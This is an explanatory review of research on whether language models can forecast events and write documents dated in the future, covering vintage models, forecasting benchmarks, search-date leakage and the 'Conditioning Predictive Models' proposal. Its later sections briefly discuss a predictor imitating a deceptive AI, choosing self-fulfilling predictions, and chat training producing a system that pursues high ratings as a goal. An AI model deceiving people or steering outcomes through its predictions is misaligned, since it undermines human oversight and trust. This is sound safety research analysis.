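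Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether a vintage model could come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they have run an easier test of whether models trained on text from before 1931 can write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The models solve a few problems and improve slowly as they get larger, but every correct answer is a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and wrote the function that reverses it by changing a plus to a minus. That is a real generalization, but talkie didn't have to anticipate the programming language, because the examples supplied it.

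### What does talkie say about 2026?

When asked directly about the future in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, talkie describes a Europe of a billion people with iron railroads across the continent. It expects steamships to connect London and New York in ten days, and people to spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London.

Only the population figure looks like trend extrapolation. Europe had roughly half a billion people in 1930, and talkie's prediction is about double that. The steamship prediction falls short of even the persistence baseline, because the German liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Talkie's answer about talking pictures, its namesake, is also dated. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* quotes it as predicting that they will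 never replace silent films, although Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by 1930. These answers are consistent with a model that ignores the date and draws on its whole training collection, which includes a great deal of nineteenth-century text.

Talkie's chat training may push it further in that direction. To avoid training on modern conversations, Levine and colleagues built the first stage from old reference works, and the examples they show date from 1859 to 1914. Talkie also can't infer its own 1930 cutoff, as Duvenaud wrote on social media, so it can't work out that 2026 is almost a century later.

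When asked about something from later decades, talkie tends to describe something from its own period instead. In an example from Webtekno's *1930'dan Sonrasını Bilmeyen Yapay Zekâ Modeli Geliştirildi*, it is asked about a "smartphone" sold in 2026 and describes what is in effect a small 1920s telephone, a round box with a diaphragm and a mouthpiece, whose receiver hangs on a hook and connects to the transmitter by a flexible cord. The largest *Wieszcz-XIX* model does the same with events. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answers 1896 and describes a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dates Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treats the union as one between royal houses.

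The training text contains few other clues about later years. When *Wieszcz-XIX* searched its collection for dates after 1918, the genuine ones in old documents included a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a humorous story from 1905 set in 1953. Others were scanning errors, such as a "1989" that should have read 1289. If a future year appears only in loan tables, jokes and misprints, the model has little information for answering questions about it. The model can repeat speculation about the distant future by writers of the period, but this only reflects what they imagined at the time.

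Talkie's answers about war are harder to interpret. The Decoder got an answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but that conflicts between China and Japan or Italy and Yugoslavia were possible. Futurism reports that, for another user, Talkie predicted that a world war would come in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The first answer is a sensible view for 1930, and the war prediction in the second was only three years early.

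Neither is good evidence about talkie's foresight. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and journalists tend to quote the most striking answers. Some text about the war also leaked into talkie's training data. Estimating what talkie expects would require thousands of sampled answers, and judging its calibration would require many other questions.

### Writing for a stated date in the past

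Talkie may handle 2026 badly, but language models can also be tested on dates they have been trained on. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 866 questions made from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question states a date and a context. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian might have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India.

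They score models in two ways. The first measures whether a model gives the real historical answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base version does best here, ranking the real answer highest in 39.5% of fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin and 10.8% for a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

In the second method, models write their own answers, and the ranking changes completely. Another language model compares each longer passage with real and false answers and scores it on a scale where real passages average 90. A separate program estimates when the passage was written, and a positive error in the table means that the estimate is later than the date requested.

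| Model | Score for written passages | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.2 | 84.2 |
| talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 |

OpenAI's latest models imitate the style of a given decade better than a model trained only on text from the period. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a century of text doesn't teach a model to tell the decades apart. Talkie's writing probably sounds later, on average, than the decade it is imitating because more of its training text comes from the end of the century.

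The context also affects the substance of the answer, not only its wording. GPT-5.4's score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received the right questions with the wrong dates and authors. A large model can therefore adapt what it writes to a stated period, which the models in van Adrichem and colleagues' verb-tense experiment mostly failed to do.

Success with 1884 still doesn't imply success with 2050. GPT-6 Astra has presumably been trained on text from the 1880s and on later writing about how the 1880s differed from other periods, but it has neither kind of text for 2050. It can produce text for 1884 by recalling and combining what is known about that time, much as averaging the weights of Nylund and colleagues' 2012 and 2016 models worked for the years in between. Madaan and colleagues tried to extrapolate weights past the last year, and this failed.

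Even with all this hindsight, the models exaggerate. Underwood and colleagues find that characters in imitation Victorian novels say "thee" and "thou" where real ones wouldn't, and that the women are too pious. Readers can notice this because they can compare the imitations with real novels. Models can detect it too. When a reasoning model had to choose between its own weak answer and the real passage, it chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time. The same kind of exaggeration would be harder to detect in an imitation of a document from 2050, because there is no real passage to compare it with.

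Researchers could run this test forwards with a vintage model. Talkie could write articles for 1930 and for 1980, and a program trained on text from the whole twentieth century could replace the human judges and estimate when each undated article was written. The program should date the 1980 set later. The 1980 set should also resemble real articles from 1980 more closely than the 1930 set does, since talkie could sound unlike 1930 without sounding like 1980. The year 1980 is a better choice than 1950 because talkie's known leaks concern the 1930s and 1940s.

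## Does skill at forecasting events show that a model can predict later documents?

A model can be good at forecasting events without being good at predicting later documents, because the two tasks are different. In 2026, language models began to match skilled human forecasters on questions about elections, prices and company decisions, but there is evidence that they mostly repeat the recent past when they predict text.

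One question in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Metaculus has published the prompt that its own bots receive for such yes-or-no questions. It contains the question, the exact criteria for a yes, a long summary of recent news and today's date. The model must first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It then gives its reasons and a probability.

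A model writing a news article for that date gets no such help. Its prompt doesn't single out the listing as worth mentioning, and the first sentence that mentions an outcome commits the article to it. The bots' prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is close to recommending the persistence baseline. Most things don't change in three months, so some of a bot's success may come from giving change a low probability.

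### Text and events in one benchmark

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on both text prediction and event forecasting with a benchmark called FreshBench. For text, the researchers measured the loss of open models on Wikipedia pages, BBC articles and scientific papers from different months. For events, they collected 2,769 questions from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, posted from September 2015 onwards and closed by October 2024. In many of these questions, the model has to choose the correct range from a list, for example for the US president's approval rating.

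| Model | Accuracy on events before its release | Accuracy on events in July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 66% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 53% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 63% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 50% | 41% |

Every model in the table does much worse on the later events, but only part of the drop reflects weaker forecasting. The models could have read the answers to most of the earlier questions during training, so the first column largely measures memory. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster, but a model that remembers more also has more accuracy to lose. On the same questions from the summer of 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 did slightly better than Llama 3.1, which had just come out. The models differ in ability as well as age, but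 a few extra months since training don't seem to matter much here.

Zhu and colleagues count everything after a model's release as its future. This avoids leakage, but events between the training cutoff and the release count as past even though the model had to forecast them. They list a cutoff of February 2023 for Llama 2, which came out in July, so its forecasts for those five months count towards its accuracy on the past. This makes the past score a little too low and leaves the months that should be easiest to forecast out of the future score.

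The results for text are much less clear. Three months after release, the models' loss on BBC articles had changed by between −8.5% and +7.3%, and several models' loss rose at one check and fell at the next. Only 50 articles were sampled every three months, so much of this variation is probably noise. Loss on Wikipedia never changed by more than 2%, but GPT-4o classified 98% of a sample of the pages as being about history. On scientific papers, the loss fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers had started to write more like ChatGPT. If so, later text can become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to foresight.

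They don't report how closely the two measures agree, but their tables allow a rough check on 16 open models. The correlation between the change in a model's loss on BBC articles and the drop in its event accuracy is only about 0.1. Models with lower loss on BBC articles also did no better on questions about events in July and August 2024. This suggests that the two abilities are separate, but the evidence is weak because the text scores are noisy and none of these small models got more than 34% of those questions right. The results don't support using one measure in place of the other.

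### Training a model to forecast

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model specifically to forecast events, using questions drawn from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (an example from outside the training period). A second model threw out questions that the article didn't clearly settle and kept the best of the rest. It then removed hints from the selected questions, over 40% of which contained their own answer. Further filtering left 52,183 of the initial 745,000 questions. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

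They then trained Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning. For each question the model produced eight attempts, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt gave a short answer and a probability q that the answer was right. The score was

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest, at p², when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. But a good guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of only 0.01, hardly more than no guess, and a model trained on this score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a full point for every right answer. This raises the expected score of the same guess to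 0.11, and the score is still highest when q = p. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, after the original model's release, the trained model had a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times larger. It was also more accurate than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, though some other models were more accurate still. In a smaller training run with 20,000 questions, training improved the model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. The run was tested on 207 questions from July 2025, with a score on which a model that assigns zero confidence to its answers gets 0. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, while the average score rose from −0.009 to 0.086.

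Training also taught the model new facts, because the questions covered 16 months of news that Qwen3 often treated as the future. These facts may explain some of the gain, but not all of it, since the model also became better calibrated on science and general knowledge questions. All the tested models did gradually worse from May to August, even though they could read news from up to a month before each outcome.

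Chandak and colleagues also asked questions about events as late as 2028, for which they could check only whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. After training, inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure, but the model's probabilities for an event and for its opposite became less consistent.

### How search leaks the answer

Most forecasting systems search for news before they answer. To test them on past events, researchers usually tell a search engine to return only pages from before the question was asked. Paleka and colleagues had warned, with individual examples, that such filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how unreliable they are, using about 390 Metaculus questions.

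| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff date | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that directly reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks have several causes. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article appeared beside a link to a story about a North Korean missile test in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by what it omits. If a timeline of US–Iranian conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, the model can infer that there was no war by 2024.

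El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. When the model was given pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than always saying 50%. When it was given pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, its score was 0.108. They chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so leaks probably improve scores less, on average, in published tests. They also used the same model to find the leaks and make the forecasts, though it agreed with human judges on the severity of a leak in 76% of cases.

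The clean pages did not help in this experiment, as the model scored 0.244 with no pages. Chandak and colleagues searched a fixed news archive instead of the live web and found that articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. The results may differ partly because their models could read news from after the question opened. Either way, a high score in a test with date-filtered search is poor evidence of foresight.

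### Forecasting what nobody knows yet

Live tournaments avoid this problem because the answers don't exist when the bots search for them. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of its best bots with those of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.0. In early 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. In February, while that tournament was still running, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027.

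On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot by himself, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

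In July, the Forecasting Research Institute made a more disputed claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looks at the benchmark's questions from prediction markets, where forecasters receive the current market price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August clearly beat that price, so a forecaster who copied it would have done about as well as the best of them.

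Even with these reservations, the live results are good evidence that the best systems can make justified predictions about the next few months. But the results don't separate what a model could already predict from what it learned by searching.

### How much comes from the news?

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did separate them. It tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The events began and ended between March and May 2026, after the models' cutoffs, or after their release dates where the cutoffs were unknown. Each model forecast every event at several dates, once from memory and once with a calculator-like programming tool and an archive of news up to that date. The paper's Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so its scores are higher than those in the tests above.

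| Forecaster | Brier score, no tools | Brier score, with tools | Accuracy, no tools | Accuracy, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Market prices | 0.498 | 0.498 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

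The columns without tools matter most for predicting documents, because a model that writes an article from memory has only what it learned in training. All 12 models picked the right outcome more often than chance, so they have some useful expectations about events after their cutoffs. But four of them had worse Brier scores than a forecaster that gives every outcome the same probability. These four are far too confident, like the model in the Fed chair example that gives Powell 90%.

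Tools improved the Brier score and accuracy of every model. Forecasts with tools also improved as an event went on, from an average Brier score of 0.670 in its first third to 0.606 in its last, while forecasts from memory stayed near 0.77. Most of the improvement came at dates when more new evidence had appeared, as we would expect if news reduces the part of the loss that is unavoidable without it. This skill consists of using new information well rather than extrapolating from old information.

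Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of a larger model's research and forecasts. The Qwen model's Brier score on the 230 events fell from 0.924 to 0.749. It also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4, so it may have partly learned to look things up more often.

### From a forecast to a document

There is good reason to expect forecasting skill to carry over to predicting documents. The same network produces both forecasts and documents, and it can make some forecasts without search. A model that assigns higher probability to the events that later happen will have a lower loss on the articles that report them, so training on text already rewards forecasting to some extent. If a model assigns an event a 30% chance, it would seem odd for the articles it writes about that period not to reflect that probability.

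A small experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives the argument a little support. Prompting models to answer as if looking back from the future worked comparatively well with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the prompt's wording made almost no difference with a fourth. Prompting for careful step-by-step reasoning about time also worked well, so the imagined date may not be what helped.

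The argument against is that a forecast can depend on work the model doesn't do when it samples text. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial forecasting system how likely it is that the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040. The system started three subagents, read 16 websites within two minutes, and answered 7% after five minutes. Suppose the underlying model then writes 1,000 almanac entries on the rate of colds, dated 2040. If the entries matched this forecast, about 70 would report that the rate had halved. But the research doesn't affect the entries, which depend on what the model would write after a heading with that date.

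Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that forecasting skill can be specific to the form of the question. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the model's average score on open-ended ones only from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. If practice on one kind of question transfers so poorly to another, there is little reason to assume that it transfers to predicting news articles. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their study because it is unclear how to grade them.

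A model can also infer from the question about Ukraine's prime minister that the country is about to get a new one. To write a convincing article for 17 July 2025, a model would first have to anticipate the change and then keep the rest of the article consistent with it. This takes a long series of conditional forecasts, since every invented event changes what is likely to come next. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Models have probably improved since, but it is unknown by how much.

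Forecasting skill makes it more plausible that a language model could produce good documents for a later date, but it is weak evidence that sampling text conditioned on that date already produces them. None of these studies compares a model's forecasts with its own dated writing, although the comparison would be fairly easy. A researcher could take a few hundred questions whose outcomes aren't yet known and ask a model without search for probabilities, once with written reasoning and once without. The same model would then write many short documents dated after each outcome, in a format that has to state the result, such as an almanac entry. News stories would work less well, because journalists write more about things that happened than about things that didn't.

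If the share of the model's documents with each outcome matched the probabilities it gave after reasoning, its forecasts would carry over to the documents it writes. If the share matched only the answers it gave without reasoning, the documents would lack whatever the reasoning adds. If the model put the chance of change at 30% but nearly all its documents reported no change, the documents would underrepresent the change it had forecast.

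## What follows for asking a predictor for a document dated in the future?

Some AI safety researchers want to use predictors to obtain future research, as well as to forecast single events. If a language model could write the papers that people will publish in 2050, researchers could read them now. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023), a paper on how to use powerful predictors safely, examines this idea.

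"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats a prompt as a statement that certain text exists in the world, and the model's output as a prediction of the text that goes with it, which it calls conditioning. One of its examples is to condition on what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050. To do this well, a model would have to work out a plausible course of events up to 2050, including the research done by then, and write what people would post that year.

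A prompt can specify that a post claims to solve a problem, but not that the problem has actually been solved, because it can only specify things that could appear in text. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) before the title, it wrote an introduction that said the report would present a full solution. The new heading changed what kind of document the model imitated, but the introduction is no evidence that a solution would follow. An earlier version of this example used a future date instead, but they removed it after further tests convinced them that the date's effect "wasn't clearly real".

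### What the training data is a record of

Hubinger and colleagues explain what a model might do with a future date by comparing its training data to the output of a camera. They take the comparison from Christiano and colleagues' work on models that predict what a security camera will show. Such a model might predict an image of a diamond in its vault even if it expects a thief to take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, from people writing web pages to a developer collecting, filtering and tokenizing them. A good predictor needs a model of this process as well as of the world.

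A language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones in documents that may come from any year, so it has to estimate a document's date as a hidden variable, as in the mixture formula for time-unaware models. A video model, by contrast, is trained on frames in chronological order and always predicts a later frame from earlier ones.

How the model treats a document dated 2050 therefore depends on which camera, or data-collection process, it has learned to predict. Hubinger and colleagues mention one possibility, "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". No document from 2050 can appear in that record, so a text with that date must be a story, a joke or a forecast. If the model has instead learned to predict whatever appears on these websites at any time, the text could really be from 2050. Both cameras fit training data from 2015 to 2022 equally well.

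Hubinger and colleagues think the second camera is reasonably plausible. The training text already covers many dates, and developers often train an existing model further on newer text. The model should also have some uncertainty about when its data collection stopped.

### Present-day text with a false date

Even if a model allows for real documents from later years, it may find a false date more likely. Suppose one in a million training documents is a present-day story, joke or forecast that bears the date 2040. Suppose also that the model gives a chance of 1 in 100,000 that its data runs to 2040, in which case one document in 20 would come from that year. The probability that a document dated 2040 is real is then

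g ÷ (g + f),

where g is the probability of a real document from 2040 and f is the probability of a present-day document with that date. With these invented numbers, g is 0.5 in a million and f is 1 in a million. The model would treat the date as real a third of the time, and two in three of its articles for 2040 would be imitations of present-day text about the future.

This calculation describes an ideal predictor. When a commenter on the Alignment Forum doubted that models infer hidden causes this way, one of the paper's authors replied that the inference is only a conceptual aid and that they don't expect a model to carry it out literally.

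Hubinger and colleagues guess that current models mostly write present-day text with a false date, but their evidence is informal. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. They also asked an earlier version whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it could reject an excerpt dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on US midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when none are held, and a report of snow in New York in July.

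The test only weakly supports their guess, because a model that misses such obvious clues may not be using the date consistently. Judging whether an article is authentic is also a different task from writing one. Better evidence comes from the verb-tense experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues, in which a year in the prompt rarely changed the tense.

A more detailed prompt can make a joke less likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could easily be an April Fools' joke. A prompt could show that the post was still online on other days and that reliable newspapers had covered it. This lowers f, but if the model has learned a camera that stops in 2022, g is zero and the extra detail can't make the model predict a document actually written on the later date.

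### Genuine dates and addresses

The main suggestion is to train on metadata, which is information stored alongside a document's text. Developers would label every training document with its real date and web address. A user could then ask for a future Alignment Forum post by putting the forum's address and a later date in those fields. The date field is more reliable than a date in the text, because an honest developer would record a joke's real date even if its title said 2040.

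If only one training document in a billion had 2040 in the date field by mistake, f in the example would fall to 0.001 in a million. If g stayed the same, the probability that the date is real would rise from 33% to 99.8%. Genuine metadata removes one explanation for a strange date, but it isn't evidence that data from that year will appear.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine metadata in training. Users could still enter false dates after training, as they must to request a document from 2040. This should do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data. If it predicts any text that resembles its training data, including prompts, it may learn to discount the dates users supply.

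It also matters whether the request specifies a crawl date or a publication date. A model could correctly answer a request for a page crawled in 2040 with an article from 2015, because crawlers also collect old pages, even though no page crawled today could have a 2040 crawl date. Publication dates avoid this problem but are less reliable.

Hubinger and colleagues would put the tags at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order, so the model would learn to predict the tags as well as use them. A researcher could take an article the model wrote with a 2040 date, remove the date, open a new tag and see what year the model fills in. If it usually fills in the last year of its training data, the article probably isn't much different from present-day text.

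They also suggest training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always has to predict text later than anything it has seen. They worry that nearly all the practice would be over very short intervals, so a model could become good at predicting the next day's text without learning to predict text from 20 years ahead. Li and colleagues trained models on web pages month by month, and the models still did much worse on later pages, but they received no dates. Nobody seems to have combined chronological training with genuine dates.

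### Another year or another present

It might be safer not to ask a predictor for documents dated in the future. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Excellent research dated 2050 might likewise come from an AI. A model that predicts such research could imitate a deceptive AI, and even an imperfect imitation could be dangerous.

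Predictions can also change what they predict. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall and its users sell, the price may fall because of the forecast. A model that accounts for this effect might select self-fulfilling predictions.

The alternative is to ask for a counterfactual present, such as a version of this year in which alignment research has made much more progress. This keeps the date within or close to the training range, but limits the model to what somebody could plausibly write now. A sudden breakthrough is also so unlikely that the model might predict a hidden AI was behind it, which brings back the danger the user wanted to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues take no position on which option is more useful or safer.

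### From a date to a document

A request for a document from 2040 can succeed only if the model does all four of the things in this table.

| What the model has to do | Evidence | Direct test? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the date | A date prefix helped T5 name the right person for a given year, but false dates barely affected Dvorkina's models | Yes, for years in the training range |
| Apply the date beyond its training range | T5 became less confident about changeable facts in later years, but extrapolating model weights failed | Only in part, and not for TLM-1's curve of year tokens |
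| Have justified expectations about that time | Models forecast some events from memory better than chance, and Li and Flanigan's model beat last year's word frequencies | Yes, up to about a year ahead |
| Express those expectations in whole documents | GPT-5's simulated papers were less varied than real ones | No comparison of a model's forecasts with its own dated writing |

Success on one row doesn't imply success on the next. For instance, a model could treat the date as genuine and still predict poorly what that year will be like.

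A study of *value forecasting* asked GPT-4o to predict the 2024 results of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. These results came out after the model's training. GPT-4o predicted that attitudes would continue to become more liberal, but they moved in the opposite direction, mostly among Republicans and young adults. Where attitudes reversed, repeating the previous survey's results would have been more accurate.

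On earlier surveys, language models beat straight-line extrapolation and other standard methods by a factor of 2.2, though some of that lead could come from memorized survey results. If GPT-4o had written news articles for 2024 based on its predictions, many would have described the public mood incorrectly.

### Do developers train on metadata?

Hubinger and colleagues call for more study of whether models treat text from the future as fiction. They also ask how metadata tags change a model's behavior, whether the tags a model predicts reveal what it is predicting, and how chat training changes those predictions. Later work partly answers these questions. For example, TLM-1 can predict a hidden year tag, but only within its training range. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on genuine dates and addresses and then asked it for documents from later years.

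Some pretraining methods use web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. The addresses are easy to get because most large collections of web text come from Common Crawl, which records them. Its main experiments add only the website's name, not a date.

The model trains on documents with their addresses for the first 90% of pretraining and on plain documents for the last 10%, because models trained only with addresses do worse when a prompt lacks one. A developer who did the same with dates would have to check that the model still used them after the final stage.

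*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) investigates this drawback using artificial text generated from formal grammars. Models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they inferred these properties about as well and did better on downstream tasks.

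A model trained with dates might similarly be worse at recognizing the period of a short, undated prompt. That would matter little to someone who always supplies a date, but most people who use a chat assistant don't, so its developer has a reason to leave dates out of training. The developers of leading commercial models disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to know whether those models were trained with dates.

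### After chat training

Most people use models that have been trained further as chat assistants. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the trained model is still a predictor, now conditioned on producing text that people rate highly. Training might instead produce a system that pursues high ratings as a goal. In that case, a date in the prompt would no longer condition a prediction about what text exists, and their methods for choosing safe prompts would not apply.

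They cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that supports the first view when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training then changes the probability of each text as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the original model as the starting point and the reward as evidence.

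Even in this ideal case, the update can distort what a model writes about a later year. Suppose that before chat training, 10% of a model's articles dated 2028 report a recession, and that raters score those articles one point lower than the rest. With a penalty of β = 2, the share falls to 6.3%, and with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, it falls to 1.5%. The raters' preference has lowered the model's implied probability of a recession, although they know nothing about the economy in 2028.

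Chat training can also make a model repeat one kind of highly rated answer and neglect others that are just as good, which researchers call mode collapse. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model tends to keep a wide range of outputs. RLHF penalizes a model for writing things people dislike, but not for leaving out things they would accept. If nearly all of a model's articles for 2028 tell the same story, sampling 1,000 of them does little to show how likely that story is.

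GPT-6 Astra can imitate the writing of a stated past year quite closely, so chat training doesn't stop a model from responding to dates in general. But no study seems to have compared a model's output for future dates before and after chat training.

### Objections and replies

Critics on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong have questioned both the predictions and the plan for using them. One critic accepts that a model might learn how forum posts change over the years and extend that change to 2050, but objects to the counterfactual version, which asks for posts from a safer world where researchers have had decades of calm. All of the training text comes from our world, so the model has no examples of how writing differs in a safer one.

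A defender replied that fiction and mistaken texts already describe other worlds, and that better prompts should help. The critic answered that the people who wrote those texts live in our world. A model trained on them learns what people here imagine about a safer world, rather than what people in that world would write.

That answer is convincing, but it also counts against the prediction that the critic accepts. The training text contains nothing written in 2050 either, only what earlier writers imagined about that year. A date does have the advantage that earlier years form a series a model could continue. In studies of dated language models so far, continuing the series has helped only slightly, and only for the following year.

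Another critic argues that a model which generalizes well would predict that any text dated in the future is fiction, because all such text in its training data is fiction. Training also does little to favor anything more elaborate. If a model gives a 50% chance to a real paper after a prompt that is never followed by one, its loss is only one bit higher each time. A detailed picture of the world decades ahead would reduce the loss by about that much, in rare cases.

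Genuine metadata would help with the first part of this argument by separating real dates from fictional ones. It wouldn't increase the reward for looking further ahead, since all the training documents still come from before the cutoff. A model may well learn to forecast for other reasons, such as predicting how a news story will continue, but it would still have to use that skill when writing under a future date.

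A more practical criticism is that the plan would require waiting for larger models. In the critic's hypothetical example, GPT-6 could speed up safety research tenfold with ordinary training. Getting equally useful work by conditioning alone might take GPT-8, which would be more dangerous because it is more capable. A defender of the approach largely agrees about current models but expects companies to build the larger ones anyway. Those models could influence the events they predict even if nobody asks them for documents from 2050, so the defender thinks the problem is worth studying in advance.

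Other commenters prefer the less ambitious idea of having a model imitate today's researchers and suggest many ideas for real ones to assess. This needs no future date, and the researchers being imitated can check whether the suggestions resemble their own thinking. But it gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which was to read work that would otherwise take decades.
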